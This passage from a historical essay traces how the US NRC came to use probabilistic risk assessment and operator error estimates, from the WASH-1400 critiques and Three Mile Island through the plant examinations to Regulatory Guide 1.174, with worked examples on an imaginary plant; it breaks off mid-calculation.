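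The group also took the fire as evidence that WASH-1400 gave operators too little credit. The staff made mistakes, such as not using water on the fire early on, but they improvised under pressure and, in the group's view, saved the reactor. One success is weak evidence for a general claim about operators, especially as the emergency began with a human error. The group seems to have recognised that people could learn more from the event. It regretted that they had spent so much effort arguing over whether Browns Ferry was a near miss and so little using it to measure things like human behaviour.

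### Two dissents from the verdict

Von Hippel signed the report but added a footnote to its main conclusion. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. By 1978, several hundred reactor-years without a melt had shown only that melts were probably rarer than about one in a few hundred reactor-years. WASH-1400 estimated one in 20,000, and only calculation supported the lower figure. Some of his colleagues thought that accident sequences missing from the study would at most multiply the risk by a small factor, since anything larger should have produced warning signs in several hundred reactor-years. Von Hippel questioned whether analysts could be that sure about a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

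Von Hippel's objection exposes a weakness in the group's defence of the method. A tree can be logical and still omit the sequence that destroys the reactor, so sound logic does not guarantee that analysts can ever obtain a trustworthy total from it. The group conceded that no analysis could be complete in the mathematical sense, but its members disagreed about how much this mattered. Von Hippel also dissociated himself from the section in which the others dismissed an allegation by the Union of Concerned Scientists that Rasmussen's team had dishonestly excluded evidence about quality assurance.

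The industry objected from the other side. EPRI published a comparison of the group's review with two earlier ones of its own, prepared by a contractor, Science Applications. It found general agreement except on the probability that a reactor fails to shut down when it should, and on whether the results of WASH-1400 were too high or too low, which the group had declined to say. According to the comparison, WASH-1400 could not be too optimistic by as much as a factor of 4, and its average estimate was most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. The electricity companies stood to gain from a lower figure, so this conclusion needs some caution. But the comparison also found that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, a finding with no obvious benefit to the industry. WASH-1400's prominent critic and the industry's researchers therefore agreed that the study overstated its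 precision.

### The Commission's statement of January 1979

When the NRC published WASH-1400 in 1975, its chairman called it "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 the commissioners issued a policy statement and a set of staff instructions, which Hendrie (1979), by then the chairman, sent to three congressional subcommittees. The commissioners accepted the Lewis Committee's findings, withdrew any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the study's executive summary, and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. They also said they did not regard the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable.

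The instructions to the staff were more detailed, and most of the prohibitions came with a permission attached:

| Use | Barred | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing reactors with other dangers | Quoting the overall results of WASH-1400 without their wide uncertainty | Quoting them with the uncertainty and a warning about estimates well below what experience shows |
| Ranking accident sequences or plant features | Comparisons that a lack of data would invalidate | Comparisons between sufficiently similar cases |
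| Estimating how often part of a plant fails | Absolute probabilities without adequate data | Absolute probabilities with adequate data and either measured uncertainties or a conservative analysis |
| Making a regulatory decision | The event probabilities in WASH-1400 as the principal basis | The same probabilities for comparing designs or requirements, with explicit attention to the group's criticisms |
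| Licensing a plant at a particular site | The study's model of accident consequences as the basis, until the staff had refined and tested it | The model for relative comparisons that were not the main basis of the review |

The warning in the first row closely follows von Hippel's footnote, so a doubt that only one member had recorded became an instruction to the whole staff. The similarity condition in the second row would also cover the earlier choice between an automatic starter and a better pump, although the commissioners did not give that example.

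Although no rule applied to operator error alone, the requirement for adequate data affected it more than most things, because analysts could count failed pumps far more easily than failed diagnoses. Hendrie also enclosed orders for the staff to examine the group's technical criticisms, including those about human factors, and to review how risk assessments treated human factors and statistics. The commissioners said they would consider changes to the research programmes for 1979 and 1980 to improve the data, "including that on human behavior".

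### Was the method dead?

The January statement is often said to have left probabilistic risk assessment "dead" at the NRC, and the texts offer some support for this account. The commissioners disowned the most famous result of WASH-1400, ordered the staff to search past and pending decisions for any reliance on the study, and forbade them to distribute it without the group's critique. An engineer reading this might well have decided it was safer not to cite a probability. The documents show what the commissioners permitted, but not how many people took advantage of it.

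But the account is wrong about policy. The commissioners wrote that they supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking", subject to the group's reservations. They told the staff to give special attention to the tasks that the group thought best suited to the method, such as writing new requirements, re-examining old ones, evaluating new designs and setting priorities for research and inspection. Lewis and colleagues listed studies that already used the method, on aircraft crashes, backup power systems and fragments from broken turbines, but they thought the NRC should move faster.

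The commissioners rejected the use of a calculated total to tell the public how safe reactors were. Most of the uses they explicitly allowed were comparisons, the second level of acceptance. They ruled out the WASH-1400 probabilities only as the "principal basis" of a decision, so the probabilities could still be one consideration among several. They did not say how much weight such a figure could be given, and they gave the staff until 30 June 1979 to submit detailed procedures.

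## What Three Mile Island changed

The commissioners' January 1979 statement permitted more than many NRC staff thought it did. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a 2011 NRC essay named after the report it discusses, Wellock quotes Tom Murley, who later directed the agency's reactor regulation office, as recalling that the statement had "a chilling effect on the staff". Even Herbert Kouts, who had sat on the Lewis Committee, came to remember it as harsher than it was. A review he chaired in 1990, which Taylor (1990) forwarded to the commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, described the statement as an order to avoid the method altogether. Wellock writes that risk assessment was dead for two months. On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling of a reactor that was losing water, and much of its core melted.

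### The valve and the emergency pumps

The reactor was a pressurised water reactor, in which water at high pressure carries heat away from the core. A tank of water and steam called the pressuriser keeps that pressure steady, and a relief valve on top opens if the pressure gets too high. Early that morning another part of the cooling system failed, the pressure rose and the valve opened as intended. It then stuck open, and the reactor's water began to escape through it. A light on the control panel showed the electrical signal to the valve rather than the valve's position. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

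The emergency pumps started by themselves. But as the pressure fell, water in the reactor turned to steam and pushed more water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators' training had conditioned them to hold that level steady, and they feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would have left them unable to control the pressure. They reduced the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. President Carter's commission of inquiry, under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had left the pumps alone. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) adds that the plant's managers and engineers also struggled to work out what was happening.

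The valve stayed open for more than two hours. The control room was noisy and crowded, and a shift supervisor later testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit there. These conditions made the crew's job harder, but operators at another plant had already made the same mistake. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because the pressuriser looked full. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged.

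### Whether WASH-1400 had predicted it

Supporters of risk assessment soon pointed out that WASH-1400 had named small leaks and operator error as large contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The Kemeny Commission observed that the accident was of the type the study had found most probable for a similar reactor, and Kouts's committee later said that the accident had, in effect, confirmed a prediction. That claim is fair with respect to the type of accident. The study was also right that the most likely core melt would probably kill nobody soon afterwards, since the containment at Three Mile Island held.

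Whether it was right about the frequency is much less clear. WASH-1400 had estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. If US plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by March 1979, a round figure, the chance of at least one melt by then was

1 − *e*^(−500/20,000) = 0.025, or about one in 40.

At the pessimistic end of the study's range, one melt in 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt was about one in eight. A single accident cannot refute either figure, and an analyst could argue that this one should not count because the molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel. Still, the accident gave some support to Frank von Hippel's doubt that anyone could show melts to be far rarer than experience alone implied.

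The study did worst on how the operators failed. At the imaginary plant, the operator matters only if the emergency pump has failed. At Three Mile Island the pumps worked, but the crew misdiagnosed the situation and throttled them. The event tree for the imaginary plant has no branch for this kind of error, called an error of commission. Suppose the plant loses cooling water once every ten years, and in one of every 1,000 such events the crew misreads the situation and shuts down every pump. The missing branch would add 0.1 × 0.001, or 100 per million reactor-years, to the core damage frequency, almost twice the 53 per million from everything in the model.

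Adding the branch would not have been enough, because an analyst would still have had to come up with the 0.001, and Alan Swain's error rates were mostly for slips in known tasks. The crew at Three Mile Island did roughly what their training had taught them to do when the pressuriser filled. Operators at Davis-Besse had done the same, so the error, like the valve failures at Browns Ferry, was not random. An analyst could have discovered it by reading the Davis-Besse record and asking how other crews would interpret the same instruments, but not by consulting a table of error rates.

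Checking by colleagues did not rescue the crew either, because the managers and engineers who joined them were working from the same displays.

### What the investigators asked for

Several investigations blamed the operators. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if they had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. It also examined the operators' training, the control room and the regulator's preoccupation with large pipe breaks. In a passage quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy*, Kemeny later recalled a witness who ran operator training for a manufacturer and was proud of having barred engineers from teaching the operators, on the grounds that nobody could understand the engineers.

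This diagnosis suited human reliability analysts, who listed training, displays and procedures as performance shaping factors. It also raised the standard for their work, because an analyst who studied only the control panel would miss any causes that lay in how a company trained its staff or how the NRC chose its priorities.

Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, led a separate inquiry for the NRC and reported in January 1980. He also found more wrong with management than with hardware. According to Wellock, the inquiries after the accident called for greater use of risk assessment, and in May 1980 the NRC adopted an action plan that covered human factors and risk assessment. Most of the human factors items aimed to prevent errors through better training, clearer emergency procedures, a technical adviser on each shift and a review of every control room. The plan also included the Interim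 Reliability Evaluation Program, a series of plant risk studies that would each need human error probabilities.

By 1982 the NRC's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was describing risk assessment as important for licensing reviews, new requirements, new reactor designs, and research and inspection priorities. The commissioners had encouraged nearly the same uses in January 1979, but few of their staff seem to have felt encouraged to adopt them. After the accident, the agency was more willing to use a method it already had. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of its regulation of working plants, describes how the old Atomic Energy Commission had concentrated on accidents caused by hardware failure. After Three Mile Island it was very hard for anyone at the NRC to argue that a regulator could leave operators out of its analysis.

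Three Mile Island made it more urgent to estimate operator error, but it did not improve the estimates or show that analysts could make them reliably. The accident could not supply an error probability, because calculating one from experience requires both the number of failures and the number of occasions on which crews could have failed, and nobody had been counting the occasions. It also gave reason to distrust the existing estimates, which covered its decisive error poorly. People who cited the accident as a vindication of the method tended to treat the urgent need for estimates as proof that the method worked.

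Events in Europe suggest that the methods could have won acceptance without an accident. Kouts's committee recalled that European engineers accepted WASH-1400's methods much sooner, partly because they saw them as an extension of Reginald Farmer's work in Britain. West Germany did a similar study and got comparable results, and German and Swedish plant designers changed their designs to reduce the calculated risk. In the United States, WASH-1400 faced a dispute over its executive summary. Wellock thinks the method did better once people no longer had to use it to prove that reactors were safer than everything else.

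### The handbook and its users

Swain and Guttmann's handbook was the most important document for human reliability analysis in these years. Before the accident, Sandia had planned to give the NRC a first draft by July 1979. The handbook came out in October 1980 as a draft "for interim use and comment", and by then the agency and the industry had much more reason to want it. Swain and Guttmann included a case study of two status lamps at Three Mile Island. Their sources were nuclear plants, process industries, military and factory records, laboratory experiments and expert opinion.

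No one had measured how often reactor operators err when they believe their lives are in danger, so Swain and Guttmann used a study of emergencies aboard bombers and US Army experiments in which researchers tricked recruits into thinking they were about to die. They estimated an error probability of about one in four for operators under the extreme stress of a severe accident. This evidence is probably better than a guess, but a recruit alone in a staged emergency has little in common with a team in a control room, where the danger may not be obvious for hours.

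The NRC also needed to know whether different people would get the same answer from the handbook. Three specialists, Brune, Weinstein and Fitzwater, tested this for Sandia and published the results in January 1983 as a peer review study of the draft. They gave practitioners the same set of nuclear plant problems, and the probabilities for a single problem could differ by several orders of magnitude. At the imaginary plant, even a hundredfold difference could leave two analysts using the same handbook disagreeing over whether the operator's action was a minor matter or the plant's main problem.

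Bell and Swain's companion procedure gave users more exact instructions, the usual response to such a result. An appendix contained worked exercises, some of which Weinstein and Fitzwater had revised. The procedure overlapped by about 90 percent with the human reliability chapter of the *PRA Procedures Guide*, the general manual for risk assessments that the NRC developed with professional engineering societies. A review committee had gone through a draft of that chapter at a conference in October 1981. By 1983, Swain's approach was in both a specialist handbook and the general manual, and a company that used it could tell the NRC that it was following recognised guidance.

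Guidance of this kind makes analyses easier to check. If two analysts disagree, a reviewer can see whether they chose different tables, assumed different levels of stress or judged the dependence between operators differently, but the guidance doesn't show which of them is right. Much still depended on the analyst's skill. Bell and Swain wanted a human factors specialist on the team because judging whether a plant resembled the handbook's normal conditions was "highly subjective" and took experience of several plants.

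The final handbook's answer to Three Mile Island was a curve for diagnosis. It relates the probability that a crew has not yet diagnosed an abnormal event to the time since the first clear signal:

| Minutes since the signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.0001 |

Swain and Guttmann based these values on judgement and gave them wide uncertainty bounds. The curve is practical because an engineer can calculate the time available and read off a probability, but it assumes that time helps. At Three Mile Island, two hours passed without a correct diagnosis because the crew already had an explanation that seemed to fit the pressuriser level. More time may well help a crew that is still undecided, but one that has settled on the wrong answer may not improve until something forces it to start again or somebody arrives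 with a different idea.

### Asking experts for the numbers

If the data were poor, analysts could use expert judgements collected systematically instead of improvising their own. The NRC paid for a series of studies on how to collect them, beginning with a literature review in 1982. Seaver and Stillwell's *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (1983) set out the methods. Comer, Seaver and colleagues tested two of these methods on 35 tasks at boiling water reactors in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (1984).

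In direct estimation, the simpler method, each expert writes down a probability and an uncertainty range for each task, and the analyst combines the answers. In paired comparison, experts look at two tasks at a time and choose the one operators are more likely to get wrong, without giving a probability. The more the experts agree on which task that is, the farther apart the analyst places the two on a scale.

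The scale has no units, so the analyst has to convert each task's position *s* into a probability. The usual equation is

log(HEP) = *a* × *s* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* come from a few "anchor" tasks whose probabilities the analyst claims to know already. Take an invented example in which one anchor sits at 0 on the scale with an HEP of 0.001 and another sits at 2 with an HEP of 0.1. A task at position 1 then has an HEP of 0.01. If the second anchor's true value is 0.01 and not 0.1, the same comparisons give about 0.003. The experts have not changed their minds about anything, and yet the estimate has dropped by a factor of three.

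Comer and colleagues tried anchors from several sources, including the experts' own direct estimates, Swain's handbook and simulator exercises. They found that the experts' judgements were consistent and that different methods gave reasonably similar figures, a form of agreement psychologists call convergent validity. Direct estimation was easier and seemed to produce better results. They recommended that the NRC strongly consider expert judgement, partly because it was quick and cheap.

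Their evidence supports a more limited conclusion than it may appear to. As they acknowledged, no records existed of how often operators made these errors, so they could not test the estimates against real frequencies. They had simulator figures for only four of the tasks. Agreement between the experts and the handbook gives some reassurance against careless mistakes, but Swain and Guttmann had also relied heavily on judgement, and people from the same profession can share the same misconception. Before March 1979, for example, a panel of reactor engineers might have agreed closely that no trained crew would cut back emergency cooling during a leak.

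Other teams tried to draw out the reasons behind experts' judgements. In *SLIM-MAUD*, Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984) developed a computer-assisted method in which experts rate a task on factors such as training and time pressure and weight each factor by its importance. The weighted ratings add up to an index, which the analyst converts to a probability using anchors, as in paired comparison. In *A Socio-technical Approach to Assessing Human Reliability (STAHR)*, Phillips, Humphreys and Embrey (1984) had a group of experts discuss how organisational and personal influences combined to affect operators at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. This was part of a study prompted by concern that cold water might crack a hot reactor vessel. Methods like these leave a record that an outsider can dispute point by point, which isn't possible when an expert gives only a number.

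The NRC intended to depend on judgement only temporarily. It was planning a data bank of human performance and collecting error rates from simulators, and Bell and Swain expected these to make the estimates considerably less subjective. Progress was slow, and a quarter of a century later Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues (2008), in *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods*, still saw a need for empirical tests of whether the methods were valid and consistent. Larger simulator studies were only then beginning. Liao, Bone and colleagues, in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, also called variation between results a significant issue.

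### The five-plant study and its gaps

The NRC largely stopped its human factors research in 1985, and in 1988 a National Research Council panel criticised the agency for this and urged it to rebuild the programme. The panel also thought the earlier work had focused too much on control panels and too little on how companies managed and organised their plants. In 1979 the Kemeny Commission had made much the same point about the accident. By 1988 the NRC had published guidance for calculating operator error and was relying more and more on the results, while it neglected the research that might have corrected them.

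The NRC's largest calculation of the period was NUREG-1150, a replacement for WASH-1400. It estimated the risk of severe accidents at five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had analysed. The NRC intended to use the study in carrying out its policy on severe accidents, and the head of its research office wrote that the study's credibility was critically important.

The agency had clearly learned from the reception of WASH-1400. It published two drafts, and a panel under William Kastenberg reviewed the first. The agency appointed Kouts's committee to review the second. That committee met the staff and contractors in public and included members from Britain, Sweden and West Germany. The American Nuclear Society ran another review. The circle of reviewers was still small, and Rasmussen, Kastenberg and the chairman of the Nuclear Society's group all sat on Kouts's committee. But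 these overlaps were public, and the committee checked whether the NRC had dealt with the objections to the first draft, a check nobody had done adequately for WASH-1400.

Both groups recommended in 1990 that the NRC publish the final version of the study as soon as possible. Taylor, the agency's executive director, listed some changes to make first. One was to account for improvements that the owner of the Zion plant in Illinois had promised, which were meant to reduce the frequency of certain important accident sequences. So the estimates were leading to changes at a working plant before the study was final, which is the kind of use the commissioners had hoped for in 1979.

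The treatment of human error had improved less than the review process. Analysts on the five-plant study used simplified forms of Swain's method for most operator actions, and they mainly counted actions that a crew might fail to take. Kouts's committee discussed errors of commission and the influence of management, but neither had an established place in the calculation. Analysts had many anecdotes about crews that had acted on a mistaken belief, but very little data from which to derive a probability. Eleven years after Three Mile Island, the NRC's most thorough risk study still left out most errors of the kind that had destroyed the reactor there.

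## Requiring every plant to produce its own estimates

In November 1988, before finishing the five-plant study, the NRC asked every company with a reactor to search its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The request was titled *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988), but engineers usually call it Generic Letter 88-20. By the time the companies had replied, analysts had estimated operator error for almost every commercial reactor in the country.

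The commissioners had concluded in 1985 that existing plants posed no undue risk and that there was no present basis for new general rules on severe accidents. But risk assessments of individual plants had revealed weaknesses specific to each one, which the licensee could often fix cheaply. A uniform remedy was poorly suited to such weaknesses. The NRC had considered, for example, whether every plant should have a dedicated system to remove the heat a reactor gives off after shutdown. It decided that this would not be worth the cost and that each plant would need a separate review.

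### The search and the report

Each licensee had to learn how severe accidents would unfold at its plant, find the most likely sequences, estimate the probabilities of core damage and of a radioactive release, and reduce them where necessary. The NRC left fires, earthquakes and storms for a later examination. Licensees had three years and had to answer under oath. The NRC expected the work to take each licensee about 8,100 hours, or roughly four years for one person. It wanted licensees to use their own engineers as far as possible, so that the plant's procedures and training would reflect what those engineers learned. Someone else in the company then had to review the analysis.

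The NRC would accept a PRA or any other systematic approach its staff approved. It would also accept a method from an industry research programme called IDCOR, which let analysts adapt the event trees of a similar plant. Nearly all licensees chose a PRA. Many already had one, or something like it. The others had to pay for an examination anyway, and the NRC had pointed out that they could also use a PRA to argue for changes to their technical specifications, the operating limits attached to a plant's licence, or to show that a requirement meant for other plants was unjustified at their own. The agency listed no such uses for the IDCOR method.

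In August 1989 the NRC issued instructions for the reports in *Individual Plant Examination* (NUREG-1335). A licensee had to describe the types of human failure it had considered and list its error data, their sources and the time operators would have for each recovery action. It could keep its fault trees at the plant, but its records had to be good enough for an independent expert to reproduce any part of the calculation, an advantage that outside reviewers of WASH-1400 had not had.

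The main rules in Generic Letter 88-20 required licensees to report accident sequences that contributed at least one core melt per million reactor-years or 5 percent of the plant's core damage frequency (CDF). An optimistic error probability could therefore keep a sequence out of the report. The NRC anticipated this and required licensees to discuss any sequence that fell below the threshold because credit for human recovery had cut its frequency by more than a factor of ten. The discussion had to include how complex the actions were and how much time the crew had.

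Suppose the licensee of the imaginary plant claims that, if both pumps fail, the crew can connect a fire hose and will fail to do so only once in 20 attempts. The sequence's frequency drops from 13 per million reactor-years to 0.65, which is below the threshold, but the licensee still has to explain the claim because it reduced the frequency twentyfold. A sequence that started at 5 per million and shrank eightfold would also end up near 0.6, but the licensee could leave it out.

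### The actions that mattered most

The NRC received 75 submittals covering 108 reactors and published its full account of the results in *Individual Plant Examination Program* (NUREG-1560). Camp, Dingman and colleagues gave a shorter account in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*. They counted how many submittals had identified each human action as important, and reported what share of the core damage frequency came from accidents in which that action failed.

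| Human action | Submittals that found it important | Share of CDF |
|---|---|---|
| **Boiling water reactors (27 submittals)** | | |
| Depressurise the reactor by hand | About 80% | 1 to 44% |
| Cool the containment, or vent it | About 55% for each | Generally 1 to 5%, 12% at one plant |
| Inject boron when the control rods fail | About 50% | Usually 1 to 3% |
| **Pressurised water reactors (48 submittals)** | | |
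| Switch the emergency pumps to recirculation | About 80% of those where operators have to do it | Under 1% to about 16%, average 6% |
| Feed and bleed | About 60% | Under 1% to 11%, average 4% |
| Depressurise and cool down | 52% | Under 1% to about 7%, average 4% |

Boiling water reactors have several pumps that can deliver water only when the pressure in the reactor is low. If the high-pressure pumps fail, the pressure has to be released before these pumps can work. An automatic system can do this, but the emergency procedures at most plants tell operators to block it, so they have to release the pressure themselves. This is partly why releasing the pressure was the most important human action in these reactors.

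When a pressurised water reactor leaks, its emergency pumps first draw on a storage tank. Before the tank runs dry, the pumps must switch to the water collected at the bottom of the containment. Plants built by Combustion Engineering make this switch automatically, but at 35 others operators have to carry out some or all of it. If the steam generators can no longer remove heat, the crew can fall back on feed and bleed, in which they pump cold water into the reactor and let hot water out through the relief valves.

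Camp and colleagues found no single human action that consistently accounted for a large part of the risk across plants, although they thought human actions were clearly important collectively. Sandia analysts concluded in *Human event observations in the individual plant examinations* that the HRA results did not appear to be the most significant driver of core damage frequency.

These findings depend on the error probabilities. A licensee that underestimated human error would also have reported that it did not matter much. At the imaginary plant, the operator's failure to start the backup pump contributes 10 of the 53 core melts per million reactor-years, or 19 percent. The share would have been 2 percent with an HEP of 0.001 and 70 percent with an HEP of 0.1.

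### Why the probabilities differed

Estimates for failure to depressurise a boiling water reactor differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 even among plants in the middle of the range, and the extremes lay further apart. Camp and colleagues gave the range for the switch to recirculation as shares of CDF, from under 1 percent to about 16 percent. That range reflects differences in both the HEP and how often a plant would need the action. A plant with a large storage tank, for instance, may get through a small leak without switching.

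Part of the spread in the depressurisation figures reflected real differences. One of the low values at the Cooper plant in Nebraska was for a slow accident in which operators had up to four hours to act. Some of the high values were for unusual tasks, such as releasing pressure through the main steam valves at Nine Mile Point 1 in New York. Several licensees had also worked out separate probabilities for different circumstances, including a complete loss of alternating current power. Camp and colleagues concluded that much of the variation had reasonable explanations. They were sometimes generous, as when they could not readily explain why Fermi 2 and Limerick had lower values than Dresden and Nine Mile Point 1 but thought the reason might well be some valid feature of the plants. An analyst who has seen a gap between two plants can almost always find some difference that could account for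 it, and nobody had real failure rates to check the explanation against.

The time available to operators differs between plants, but estimating it also takes a lot of judgement. Licensees' estimates of the time available to start boron injection ranged from one minute to 45, partly because the limit depends on which condition the crew is trying to avoid. On Swain and Guttmann's diagnosis curve, going from 20 minutes to 30 reduces the probability of failure tenfold. Two engineers who disagree about how fast a pool of water heats up can therefore reach very different estimates of how likely operators are to fail.

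Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, criticised the methods that licensees had relied on most. Some broke a task into small steps, as Swain had done, but had no rule for when to stop dividing. Others used a curve to read off the probability of failure from the time available. Analysts could do this without studying the task, and he thought they abused the curve because it was easy to use and looked objective. If the available time was more than about three to five times the typical response time, the curve gave implausibly low probabilities, and some specialists set a minimum, such as one in 100,000. It was also hard to decide when to start the clock, and Dougherty gave the switch to recirculation as an example. Operators know from their training that the tank will run out, so starting the clock at the alarm ignores the time they have had to prepare, but starting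 it at the beginning of the accident is no better.

The Sandia analysts nevertheless found no evidence that the probabilities varied systematically with the method. This is limited reassurance, because two methods can give the same results on average while the people using them disagree widely, as practitioners did when Sandia tested a draft of Swain's handbook. A method that only one or two licensees used could also be badly wrong without creating a visible pattern.

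Some differences arose before anyone chose a probability. If a boiling water reactor fails to shut down, low pressure can make it unstable, so operators are supposed to block the automatic depressurisation system. Some licensees assumed that the core would be damaged if operators forgot. Others assumed damage only if something else also went wrong, and some left the action out of the model. Comparing HEPs cannot capture these differences, because a licensee that left the action out has no HEP for it.

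Neglected dependence between errors is also hard to find by comparing one action across plants, because two licensees can agree on the probability of each error and still disagree widely about the chance of both. Emergency cooling has two trains, or duplicate sets of equipment. In an NRC study of the switch to recirculation at a representative plant, human errors that disabled both trains were among the important contributors to core damage frequency, as was failing to enter the required procedure. An analyst who treated operator errors on the two trains as independent could have missed much of that risk.

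### What the NRC's approval meant

The staff's review of the submittals was limited in scope. According to the NRC, a favourable conclusion would mean that the analysis probably represented the plant and how people ran it, and that it could have found previously unrecognised weaknesses. It would not mean that any particular human error probability was correct. The reporting thresholds were not safety limits, and each licensee set its own criteria for what counted as a vulnerability. If a review showed that a plant did not meet the regulations, the NRC could require changes regardless of cost. It would recommend improvements beyond the regulations only if the benefit was substantial and justified the expense.

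The submittal for the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania illustrates how much this left open. Its estimate of the probability that operators would fail to depressurise the reactor was the lowest for any boiling water reactor, and Camp and colleagues called it "clearly an outlier". They attributed it directly to the licensee's HRA method and said it was consistent with many of the plant's other human error probabilities. A licensee whose human error probabilities are all too low will underestimate the risk from operator error relative to the risk from pump and valve failures, and may buy equipment when its crew needs training.

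HRAs for plants other than Susquehanna also drew criticism. Camp and colleagues, a group from the NRC, Sandia and a contractor, wrote that many licensees had failed to perform high-quality HRAs and might have obtained probabilities that were wrong for their plants.

The NRC could have made the estimates more uniform by prescribing a single method, but that would not necessarily have made them better. Camp and colleagues describe a licensee that assumes, without checking, that its training and control room are average, and then accounts properly for the time available. Its human error probability will probably be similar to other licensees', but may still be too high or too low for that plant.

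The programme seems to have been useful for finding weaknesses in equipment, despite the poor HRAs. Systems such as cooling water and electrical power proved important at most plants, because one failure there can disable several safety systems at once. Engineers can trace those connections whatever HEP the model contains. Each licensee came away with a model of its own plant, engineers who had helped to build it and a list of possible improvements. This was mostly acceptance at the second level, as a basis for comparing one weak point with another. But the NRC also hoped the examinations would help to verify that plants were consistent with its safety goals, and for that the absolute size of the estimates mattered.

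The examinations were less suited to finding weaknesses in how crews think. Dougherty said they were known to omit mistakes in diagnosis and decision making. He also gave an example of how hard such mistakes are to define. In an emergency at Davis-Besse, operators delayed using a procedure that no plant had ever used, because they were working on a plan that would make it unnecessary, and the plan succeeded. By his account, the NRC kept the plant shut for 14 months over the violation, and the company later changed the procedure to match what the operators had done. An analyst modelling the risk of this event beforehand would have had to decide whether following the procedure counted as success or failure.

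Dougherty saw a diminishing future for new work on HRA in the nuclear industry, just when the examinations had demonstrated the need for it. The NRC later wrote that practitioners still lacked consistency and that their methods often produced different results. The NRC and the engineering societies tried to manage the problem with written requirements. It had become harder to ignore because licensees were using later versions of the models from the examinations to request licence changes.

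## Deciding how much weight the estimates may carry

A licensee that wants to change the terms of its licence, for example to test a pump less often, needs the NRC's permission. Since 1998 it has been able to support its request with a risk assessment under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174. In the plant examinations, each licensee had decided what counted as a vulnerability, but in the guide the NRC states how large an increase in calculated risk it will normally consider and what a licensee has to show besides the calculation. The current revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also restates the two policies behind the guide.

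### From safety goals to thresholds

In August 1986 the commissioners issued a policy statement on safety goals. They defined an acceptable risk from nuclear plants as 0.1 percent of the other risks the public faces. Comparing a plant with that goal directly is difficult, because the analyst has to model how radioactivity would spread and whom it would harm. The NRC therefore lets licensees use two simpler measures. CDF stands in for the risk of dying later from cancer. The large early release frequency (LERF) stands in for the risk of dying soon after the accident. It counts accidents in which radioactivity escapes the containment before emergency measures such as evacuation can take effect. The guideline values are 100 core damage accidents and 10 large early releases per million reactor-years.

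In the second policy, issued in August 1995, the commissioners wanted the agency to use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, and as a complement to the traditional design rules. They had also supported wider use in January 1979, but by 1995 nearly every licensee owned a risk model, and the new policy gave licensees a reason to use it. PRA was to help remove unnecessary conservatism from existing requirements, although it could also support new ones. The commissioners also wanted estimates to be as realistic as practicable. For operator errors, being realistic is harder than being cautious, because an analyst with little data can always choose a pessimistic HEP but may have no way to find a realistic one.

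Regulatory Guide 1.174 followed in July 1998. The notice announcing it, the NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), presents it as a method for licensees who choose to use risk information. A licensee can still argue from traditional engineering alone, though the staff may ask for a risk estimate if the request goes beyond positions they have already approved. The guide has five principles:

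1. The change meets current regulations, unless the licensee is asking for an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with defence in depth, the practice of providing successive layers of protection.
3. The change maintains sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals.
5. The licensee monitors the effects of the change.

Only the fourth principle has numerical thresholds, which apply to both measures of risk:

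| Increase in CDF, per million reactor-years | Increase in LERF, per million reactor-years | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 0.1 | Considers it without a calculation of the plant's total risk, unless there are signs that the total is well above the guideline values |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the licensee can reasonably show that the total is below 100 for CDF and 10 for LERF |
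| Above 10 | Above 1 | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC describes the boundaries as indicative and deliberately blurry, and its staff and managers examine a request more closely as the results approach a boundary. The NRC also expects licensees to track the combined effect of successive changes, since five changes that each added 4 per million would together add 20 per million.

The NRC considered, in theory, a more generous policy of letting licensees drop any measure that adequate protection did not require and that brought little benefit for its cost. Instead, it permitted only small increases in risk, because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry.

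### Replacing an automatic signal with an operator

Much can depend on one HEP when a plant change gives operators a new task. Suppose that a certain kind of pipe leak happens at the imaginary plant once in 100 years. A backup pump should replace the lost water, but it fails once in 100 demands. When the pump fails, a valve has to open to let in water from a tank. The plant needs the valve 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year. At present a signal opens the valve automatically and fails once in 100 demands. The signal has sometimes opened the valve when nothing was wrong, so the licensee wants to remove the signal and have an operator open the valve by hand. Its analysts estimate an HEP of 0.05 for this task.

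The probability that the valve stays shut rises from 0.01 to 0.05, so the increase in CDF is

0.0001 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.000004, or 4 per million reactor-years.

The plant's total CDF goes from 53 to 57 per million, and the request falls in the middle row of the table. But the crew might be so busy trying to restart the pump that they would miss the need for the valve half the time. With a true HEP of 0.5, the increase is

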